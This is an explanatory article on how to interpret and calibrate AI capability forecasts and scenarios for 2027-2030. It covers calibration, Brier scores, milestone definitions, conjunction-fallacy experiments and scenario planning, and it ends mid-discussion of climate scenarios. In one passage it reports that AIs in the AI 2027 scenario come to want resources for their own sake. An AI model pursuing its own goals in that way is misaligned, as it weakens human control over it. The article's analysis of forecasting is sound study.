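# Forecasts or scenarios: how to treat and calibrate projections of AI capability for 2027 to 2030

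## What forecasts and scenarios are, and what is being projected

Projections of AI capability are statements about what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, such as write all of a company's software, run a research programme without human help, or do any office job. Research groups, governments, AI companies and academics publish them, and many now concern the years 2027 to 2030. Some projections attach a probability to a claim that anyone can later check. Others tell a connected story of how events might unfold, sometimes in great detail and often with no probability. People cannot score a story against events as they can a probability, but a story may prepare them for something they had not thought of, even if it never comes true.

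### One claim, four forms

One projection is that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to take over the programming at a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, calls such a system an Automated Coder (AC). A system qualifies if the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

A forecast of this event needs a probability, a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true. One might run: "There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2028 at least one of the three largest AI companies will have told an independent auditor that it would make that choice." (The 60% is only an illustration.)

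A conditional forecast gives a probability that holds only if something else is true, for instance "a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI development". If a slowdown happens, the forecast can't be scored. To work out the overall probability, a reader also needs the chance of a slowdown and the probability of an Automated Coder if one happens. Suppose these are 30% and 10%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, or 45% rather than 60%. Such conditions are easy to miss. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters were assuming that no slowdown would happen. All its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

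The claim can also come from arithmetic. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, estimated in the same update that AI made software engineers at AI companies about 2 times as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. This date is a projection in the narrow sense, meaning that it follows if the assumptions hold. The World Bank's climate glossary separates projections from predictions on this ground. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, adds that a projection becomes a forecast once someone brands it "most likely". It also notes that, in general usage, a projection is any description of the future and the pathway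 to it, so the word covers both forecasts and scenarios.

A scenario presents a claim about AI capability as a series of events. For example, it might describe a company that finds, early in 2028, that its engineers no longer catch mistakes that its coding agents miss. The company moves the engineers to other work, a rival a few months behind does the same, and by autumn a parliament is debating what the companies owe the people they let go. Under the IPCC's definition, a scenario must be coherent, internally consistent and plausible, but it need not be likely.

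### Three kinds of scenario

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sorted scenarios by the question their users want answered. Scenarios about what will happen are usually called predictive, those about what can happen are called exploratory, and those about how someone can reach a chosen target are called normative.

A predictive scenario is meant to describe the future accurately. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) write in *AI 2027* that their "goal is predictive accuracy", though they also call their story one of many possible futures. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onwards and splits into two endings, a race and a slowdown. The year in the title was their modal, or single most likely, year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do almost everything people can. Their median years, by which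 they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

Small numbers show how the two come apart. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 10% on 2029, 8% on 2030, and spreads the rest over later years and "never". The modal year is 2027, yet the running total passes 50% only in 2030, and the forecaster thinks it 80% likely that the event will not happen in 2027. (Events have so far moved at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, by the AI Futures Project's count of August 2026.)

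Not everyone would call *AI 2027* a scenario. Börjeson and colleagues concede that early developers of the method, such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, would not have applied the word to anything predictive, and the IPCC's definition excludes forecasts. The *AI 2027* web page describes it as a "scenario forecast", which is accurate but also causes much of the difficulty in interpreting it.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is exploratory. It sets out five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The foreword states that they are "not predictions", and estimating their likelihood was outside the office's scope. Officials are meant to test whether a policy would still work in each future.

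A normative scenario starts from a goal and works out a route to it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) until 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". It still contains a projection, because in the story superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. Readers can judge that date separately from the plan.

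### Calibration, scores and resolution

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. If a forecaster gives a claim 80% and it fails, the probability may have been too high, or the forecaster may have been unlucky. Distinguishing the two requires many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if claims come true about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability should come true.

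The commonest measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so anyone whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by forecasting 0.5 for every question.

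Squaring the errors rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster gives ten claims a probability of 0.8 each, and eight of them happen. The average score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Giving all ten 0.95 would have produced a worse average of 0.18, and giving them 0.6 would have produced 0.20. If a forecaster has to give all ten claims the same probability, the one that matches the actual frequency gets the best score.

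Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative. If half of twenty claims come true, a forecaster who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but the forecasts do not show which claims are more likely to come true. Another forecaster gives 90% to ten claims, nine of which come true, and 10% to the other ten, one of which comes true. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better score, 0.09, because the forecasts mostly separate the claims that come true from those that do not.

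All of this depends on resolution, which means deciding whether a forecast came true by a rule the forecasters fixed in advance. A good rule relies on something outsiders can look up. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The answer will come from METR, which tests AI systems and publishes their "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

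The last of the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is at the other extreme. It reads "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that it comes with no definition, so it is hard to see what anyone will grade it against a year from now. Outsiders can sometimes make such a claim checkable by adding a definition. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 in fairly general terms. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplied a definition precise enough to check and put the probability at about 6%. However, a definition written by an outsider may not match exactly what the company meant.

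Many studies of AI forecasting compare experts with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in earlier contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines superforecasters as those who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of the tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, an American government agency, ran in the 2010s. The tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitics, so whether superforecasters' skill carries over to AI needs to be tested.

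In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that long-range AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts from which to judge calibration. They add that some of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from different definitions of AGI, although people who share a definition and the same data still differ widely.

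### Four milestones

To get away from "AGI", forecasters have defined narrower events. Four of them recur.

| Milestone | Reached when | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI | AI research, including the choice of experiments |
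| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | All cognitive work |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | All work, physical work included |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives exact tests for the milestones from AC to TED-AI. An Automated Coder (AC), placed in a present-day AI company with 5% of its computing power, must get as much coding done as the whole human staff would without AI. A SAR must also have what the project calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. It must match a research staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher. A TED-AI, given three months of preparation and the resources of a large technology company, must be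 able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, a category that excludes jobs such as plumbing and surgery.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, is a more demanding milestone. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) told respondents to exclude only tasks in which being human is intrinsically an advantage. An earlier questionnaire, reproduced in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gives jury service as the example and adds, "Think feasibility, not adoption." So HLMI can arrive years before most people lose their jobs to it.

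The definitions limit which probabilities are consistent with each other. A SAR must also be an Automated Coder (AC), so SAR cannot be more likely than AC by the same date. Machines that do every task also do the cognitive ones, so HLMI should not be rated more likely than TED-AI. A forecast of SAR in 2027 and HLMI in the 2040s is still consistent, because HLMI also requires physical tasks, and the robots to do them would still have to be built.

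Labels are a less reliable guide than definitions to what is being projected. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI stands for "human-level machine intelligence" and covers only cognitive tasks, and the median forecaster expected it in 2030. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, HLMI is defined more broadly, and respondents gave even odds of it by 2047. The definitions explain only part of the gap, because the respondents were also different people answering at different times, but it would still be a mistake to treat the two dates as answers to the same question.

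### AI in December 2026

AI now speeds up its own development. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of that size by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive of their model runs. They revised their dates on 10 November, and all of them now think that SAR will likely arrive in 2027 if no one substantially and deliberately slows development. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to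 October and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected less progress than occurred.

The period from 2027 to 2030 begins in less than four weeks and ends in four years. Some claims about it can be checked within months, but others will have to guide laws, investments and careers long before anyone can check them, so it matters how we treat them. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use AGI forecasts the way defence ministries use contingencies, preparing for whatever is plausible and grave without first agreeing on how likely it is. Lifland and colleagues argue from the probabilities themselves, and conclude from a likely SAR in 2027 that the industry should urgently pause or slow down. The first question is therefore whether to treat a given projection as a forecast, to be believed to a stated degree, or as a scenario, to be planned for regardless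 of its odds. The second is how to arrive at a trustworthy probability when a decision depends on one.

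## How probable a detailed story is: the arithmetic and the experiments

To treat a scenario as a forecast, a reader has to know how likely it is to come true. Each added detail lowers that probability or, at best, leaves it unchanged, yet readers often find a story more likely as it gains detail. In experiments since the 1970s, people have judged outcomes more likely once they had a cause for them or had merely imagined them.

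### The conjunction rule

Two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every future that contains both A and B also contains A. This is the conjunction rule. For a longer story, the probability of the whole is a product:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For the story to have a 50% chance, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

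It is easy to forget that each step's probability must be conditional on the steps before it. Suppose that AI taking over most AI research in 2028 looks 30% likely today, but 80% likely if AI has taken over coding in 2027. In a story where AI takes over coding in 2027, the right factor for the research step is 0.8. A critic who multiplied by 0.3 would greatly underestimate the story's probability.

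A story with a probability of 11% can still be the likeliest one available. If each of the ten steps could go only one other way, and a departure didn't change the odds of later steps, there would be 1,024 possible stories. The writer's version, which takes the likelier option at every step, would be at least four times as likely as any other. There would still be an 89% chance that events departed from it somewhere. One or two departures would be the most common result, and there would be a 68% chance that at least eight of the ten steps came true.

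*AI 2027* took roughly this approach. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, explained that they tried to choose what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing and government involvement, but then had to fill in details they knew to be unlikely. For instance, the AIs in the story come to want, for their own sake, things that help with almost any goal, such as resources. Lifland recalled giving this a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. By the conjunction rule, that one detail caps the probability of the full story at 20%, however good its dates are. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted this because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague and wanted people to be able to check years later who had been right.

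The dates in a scenario can be sound even if the plot fails. The probability that an event happens in 2027 is the total probability of all the stories in which it happens that year, including those nobody wrote down. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. If the leading companies turned out to be level, the plot would be wrong on that point, but the arrival date of AGI might hardly change. The date does depend on other parts of the plot. When a story reaches superintelligence quickly because AIs take over AI research, its date fails if they turn out to be poor at research. A reader who wants to keep the date and discard the plot has to check which steps the date depends on.

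### Modal and median years

Uncertainty about an arrival date is usually lopsided, because a future event cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades from now. Forecasters often represent this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The distribution has two parameters, the median wait and the spread, σ (sigma).

Take a median of 4 years, counted from the publication of *AI 2027* in April 2025, and a σ of 0.8. The numbers are only an illustration, though the median lies between those that two of the authors held at the time (2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland). With this spread, there is about a two-in-three chance that the wait is between 1.8 and 8.9 years. The curve peaks at

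median × e^(−σ²) = 4 × e^(−0.64) ≈ 2.1 years,

which is May 2027. The chances for each calendar year, rounded to the nearest percentage point, are:

| Year | Arrival in that year | Arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (from April) | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 13% | 15% |
| 2027 | 17% | 32% |
| 2028 | 15% | 47% |
| 2029 | 12% | 59% |
| 2030 | 9% | 67% |

The most likely year is 2027, but the probability of arrival by the end of that year is about one in three. The median is April 2029, and about a third of the probability falls after 2030.

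The modal year can also move earlier because the forecaster has become less certain, even if they don't expect faster progress overall. If the median stays the same but σ rises from 0.8 to 1, the peak, or most likely date, moves from May 2027 to September 2026.

A forecast's median moves later as time passes without the event. If the event had not happened by the end of 2026, someone who held this distribution would have to drop the 15% assigned to earlier dates and scale up the rest, even if they had learned nothing else. The chance of arrival in 2027 would rise from 17% to 20%, and the median would move from April to November 2029.

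### What *AI 2027* predicted

Around the turn of 2026, several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had moved its predictions later. In January, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year, 2027, with new figures that were medians or came from a model run on median settings. It added that some articles had implied the team had been confident of 2027, and that four had attributed to Kokotajlo a default result on the project's website that used Lifland's settings.

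Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 in January 2026. Counting from the middle of 2028, that is a delay of about two and a half years. If one starts from the middle of the modal year instead, the delay appears to be three and a half. So the newspapers were right that the date had moved back, but this comparison overstates the move by a year. (Both authors have revised their dates again since.)

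The authors were partly responsible for the misreading. They had put the modal year in the title and, as they admitted, had not reported their medians very prominently. They added a note about this to the scenario's web page only in November 2025. The confusion also arose because 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began the first draft in January 2024, and it stayed there until early 2025. His co-author Lifland had a median of 2038 when drafting began, 11 years later than Kokotajlo's. In the comments under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the authors reported that they had contacted each publication. Only one answered, and it denied any error.

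If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2027, the story will have been wrong, but the probabilities behind it may still have been reasonable. The illustrative distribution above gives a 32% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. That forecast would get a Brier score of 0.10 if AGI did not arrive by then and 0.46 if it did.

### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

The best-known experiments on detail and probability are in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers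 would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. The geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second group's estimate was over three times higher, although the two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone.

The same thing happened, more weakly, with a 30% fall in American oil consumption. Forecasters gave it a 0.22% chance on its own and a 0.36% chance together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. Among 245 students, the estimated probability was 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

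Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. It seems quite possible that Washington would break off relations if Soviet troops entered Poland, and that impression raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen. Another of their experiments supports this. They asked students whether a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. When the age instead described an unrelated man, which removed the link between age and illness, the error rate fell to 29%.

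Expertise gave little protection against this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank symptoms by their probability for a particular patient. On average, in 91% of the direct comparisons, the physicians broke the rule by ranking a rare symptom together with a typical one above the rare symptom alone. When another group of doctors later discussed their own mistakes on the same questionnaire, most seemed surprised and dismayed.

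The authors warned against estimating probabilities by writing scenarios. A plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps makes a good story, but its failure is harder to picture because it can happen in many ways, each unlikely. In the ten-step example above, each story with exactly one departure has a probability of only 2.7%, but there are ten such stories, and together they are two and a half times as likely as the original. The authors did not object to using scenarios to stimulate the imagination or establish that an outcome is feasible.

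### Imagining and unpacking

Imagining an event may be enough to make it seem more likely, even without a cause to explain it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, ran an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Students who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did students who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. In later experiments, people who had imagined being arrested or winning a contest believed more strongly that it could happen to them. The effect also extended to behaviour, as homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when a company offered it.

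These experiments used a single outcome. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested what happens when experts work through many outcomes, as they would in a scenario workshop, and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes one exercise about whether Canada would break up. When experts were asked only that question, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the question into combinations of separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and the probabilities experts gave for these added up to 1.58 on average.

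Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes forecast better in the rest of his research, but in this exercise they did worse than anyone, with totals that averaged 2.09.

Scaling the numbers down until they add up to 1 does not restore the original judgement. Suppose an expert starts with 30% for a break-up of Canada and 70% for unity. The expert then imagines six ways the country could break up and gives each 15%, which makes 90%. With the 70% for unity, the total is 160%. Dividing everything by 1.6 puts the break-up at 56%, nearly double the starting figure, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. In Tetlock's exercise, rescaling left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

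Econlib (2006), an economics website, also reports that Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy, in which experts raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen. Foxes who specialised in the topic raised theirs the most. One explanation is that they knew enough to make each path convincing, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd ones.

Two topics are a small sample, however. If things mostly stay as they are, any exercise that makes people take change more seriously will make their forecasts worse. Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point, and a slightly different vote might have made the foxes look perceptive. The probability totals above 1 are firmer evidence, because they are wrong regardless of the outcome. They should worry anyone who has read five vivid accounts of how AI could automate research by 2028 and none of how it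 could stall.

### Outcomes that nobody had pictured

Raising a probability is a mistake only if the original estimate was already high enough. *Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study in which researchers showed hospitality managers a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with six of the twelve causes removed from one branch. Managers who kept those causes in mind should have moved the missing probability to "all other", but they moved very little of it. They overlooked causes from their own industry because nobody had listed them.

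The forecasters in Istanbul therefore have a partial defence. Those who answered the plain question may not have thought of Poland at all, and the mention of an invasion may have usefully reminded the other group of it. The two averages still contradict each other, but the higher one may be more sensible than the 0.14%. The experiment can't show which is better, and neither can the fact that relations survived 1983, since both groups thought a break very unlikely.

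A detailed scenario of AI progress might help in the same way. People who have never pictured AIs doing AI research may give rapid progress too low a probability, and a story could correct that, but only if it contains something they had not already expected. The usual instructions for writing scenarios may not produce such a story. Scenario planners usually ask for "plausible" extremes, believing that this stretches people's thinking further than asking for "probable" ones. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked participants for extreme values of outcomes such as British deaths from further waves of coronavirus. One group gave extremes that were still "probable", another gave extremes that were still "plausible", and a third gave "surprising" ones. The "plausible" and "probable" values did not differ significantly,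 while the "surprising" values were more extreme. The complexity of the causal diagrams that participants worked from made no difference.

So a story can correct an omission, but how much it should raise the outcome's probability depends on how badly readers had neglected that outcome before, which they can't judge from how vivid the story is.

### How much depends on wording

Some conjunction errors may be misunderstandings. In the most famous problem, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Some of them might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman gave other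 students a version in which the first option was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Still, 57% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

Counting people instead of judging percentages helped much more. When students estimated what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. That share fell to 25% when students estimated how many out of 100 men belonged to each group, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

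The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used results like these to argue that many supposed biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins describes the dispute that followed in 1996, and sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme but much less with the wish to discredit the earlier findings. That seems fair, because Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported the effect of frequencies, and had also found that 56% of students still preferred the feminist bank teller when choosing which option to bet on.

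The objection about hidden meanings is weaker against the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one version of the question and so had no reason to read "suspension of relations" as "suspension without an invasion". But this design also means that the contradiction appears only between the group averages, not in any individual's answers. Tversky and Kahneman also considered whether people rank statements by how informative they would be if true. A forecast of 6–9% inflation is more useful than one of 3–12%, although it is less likely to be right. They doubted that this way of ranking explains the errors, since it cannot account for bad bets, but it may be one reason people find detailed forecasts attractive.

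### Professional planners

The laboratory results cannot show how often professional planners make these mistakes at work. Tversky and Kahneman wrote their problems to bring out errors, and warned that the results are not an unbiased estimate of how common those errors are. The professionals in Istanbul answered a questionnaire about remote events, with nothing at stake. A planning team may spend months developing its scenarios and arguing over them, often without attaching any probabilities.

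Direct tests of scenario planning are rare. In a literature search for *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three experiments on whether it changes managers' judgement, all with students. In one of the two that measured confidence, business students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests less confidence, while in the other, psychology undergraduates became more confident.

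Phadnis and colleagues therefore studied real planning workshops at American transport agencies. Experts judged whether to make particular investments, such as roads and ports, over a 30-year horizon, before and after a day working with several scenarios. At a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgements changed, either in the recommendation or in the expert's confidence in it. At an ocean port, 69% of 285 changed. Overall confidence barely moved, however, because the individual changes largely cancelled out. At the port, the average was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after.

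Halfway through the day, when each expert had worked with only one scenario, judgements had moved towards investments that were useful in that scenario and away from those that were not. This is closer to the position of someone who has read only *AI 2027*. There was no control group because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so some of the changes might have come from a day of discussion with well-informed colleagues. The researchers also measured confidence in investment advice rather than the probability of a scenario.

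The best evidence on accuracy comes from the American intelligence forecasting tournament that produced the superforecasters. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of scenario training, the same amount of probability training, or no training. The scenario course taught people to generate more possible futures, but also warned them about incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 1. In the first year, people with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training, and those with probability training were the most accurate.

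The gains were modest. The tournament's Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so on yes-or-no questions it is twice the score used so far. Among people who worked alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Among people in teams, scenario training improved first-week scores from 0.42 to 0.36, but by the last week the scenario-trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones, at 0.24 against 0.22. Scenario exercises had confused the foxes in earlier work by Tetlock, who was also one of the researchers here, but they did no general harm when they came with instruction in their pitfalls. However, the questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so forecasters never had to judge a chain of events that ran for several years.

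## Planning with scenarios that carry no probabilities

People who plan with scenarios write several accounts of the future, usually without assigning them probabilities, and look for decisions that would turn out tolerably whichever account came closest to the truth. Using several accounts also helps keep planners from relying too heavily on a single vivid one. The approach is meant for cases where a bad outcome would be serious and people can't agree on its probability. Several governments and international bodies now apply it to AI.

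### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, wrote scenarios in the 1950s about how a nuclear war might start and what each side would do next. Nobody could work out the odds from past cases, because two nuclear powers had never fought one. Kahn argued that officers who refused to imagine a nuclear war would plan badly for it.

Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are right often enough for managers to rely on them, but fail when conditions change sharply, which is when managers need them most.

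In the early 1970s, the oil industry expected demand to keep growing and exporters to keep meeting it. Wack's team worked out that this would require what he called three miracles: companies would have to find enormous new fields, exporting countries would have to pump as much as their customers wanted, and no war or harsh winter could put extra strain on supplies. The oil shock followed in October 1973.

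This was close to a forecast. Wack separated real uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose effects have not yet arrived. For example, heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin means a flood downstream a few days later. A future that needs three miracles is also plainly improbable. The best-known success of scenario planning therefore rested partly on a judgement of likelihood, though Wack put no percentage on it.

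### How planners build and use a set of scenarios

Planners list the forces that could affect their decision and pick out those that are important and uncertain. They combine different outcomes of these forces into a few contrasting futures and test their plans in each. In the simplest version, they cross two uncertainties to get four futures. For example, AI progress could be fast or slow, and few or many companies could control it.

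The British Government Office for Science used a larger version for its first AI scenarios, which it developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Its five uncertainties were capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics, and each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked every pair of outcomes and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers.

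Planners can save a lot of work by checking which pairs of outcomes cannot occur together. Nine yes-or-no uncertainties give 512 combinations, and ruling out one pair removes a quarter of them. For example, if planners decide that an AI arms race cannot happen unless AI can automate AI research, they can drop the 128 combinations that include an arms race but not that capability.

Planners may also drop futures that are plausible but not useful to them. They might leave out a world in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them, because it gives a government little to prepare for. So a future's absence from the set doesn't mean it is unlikely. It also doesn't follow that each scenario in a published set of five has a 20% chance.

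For example, officials could test a plan to expand retraining once office workers start losing their jobs. In the British scenario "Augmented Growth", many new roles appear and unemployment stays stable, so the plan works. In "Transformation Economy", large and sudden job losses begin in 2029, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. A scheme that waits for the unemployment figures would start too late. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining capacity and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. The test therefore suggests passing the laws and building the capacity now, but waiting for evidence of job losses before spending most of the money. Officials can reach this conclusion without agreeing on how likely "Transformation Economy" is.

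### Robust decision making

Officials can talk through five scenarios in a workshop, but not thousands. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) described a way to use computers to examine thousands of them. They developed it for what they call deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works or how likely its outcomes are.

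Robust decision making starts with a proposed policy. Analysts run it through a computer model under thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions that the failures have in common. They then change the policy to deal with those conditions and run it again. They often judge policies by regret, the gap between how well a policy does in a given future and how well the best available policy would have done there.

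The table below is a small example with invented numbers. The first figure in each cell is a policy's net benefit in that future, and the figure in brackets is its regret. The last two columns give expected values, which are the benefits weighted by two different sets of odds for the three futures.

| Policy | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Worst regret | Expected value at 60%, 35%, 5% | Expected value at 20%, 40%, 40% |
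|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 6 (2) | −40 (50) | 50 | 6.1 | −11.6 |
| Build capacity to test AI and respond | 5 (5) | 8 (0) | −5 (15) | 15 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Emergency programme | −10 (20) | 2 (6) | 10 (0) | 20 | −4.8 | 2.8 |

Building capacity keeps the worst regret low. Waiting has the highest expected value under the first set of odds, and launching the emergency programme has the highest under the second. Building capacity ranks just behind the best option in both cases, which is why a robust policy like this appeals to people who can't agree on the odds.

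The table also shows that planners may need only a rough idea of the odds. If they hold the chance of a stall at 60%, building capacity beats waiting once the chance of acceleration exceeds about 7%, so they only have to decide whether that chance is above or below 7%. Lempert and colleagues use probabilities in much this way. They first identify the conditions under which a policy fails, then ask how likely those conditions would have to be to justify a different choice.

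Minimising the worst regret has a serious weakness, however, because the answer depends on which futures are in the table. Suppose someone adds a catastrophe in which waiting scores −100, building capacity −60 and the emergency programme −20. The worst regret from building capacity rises to 40, while that of the emergency programme stays at 20, so the rule now selects the emergency programme, and would do so even if the catastrophe had a one-in-a-million chance. Whoever decides which futures are plausible enough to include is therefore judging probability, but with only two possible values, in or out.

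### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists argued about the same problem 25 years ago. In 2000, the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The following year, it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100. Policymakers wanted to know how likely different amounts of warming were, because the lower figure might be manageable but the upper one would be disastrous.

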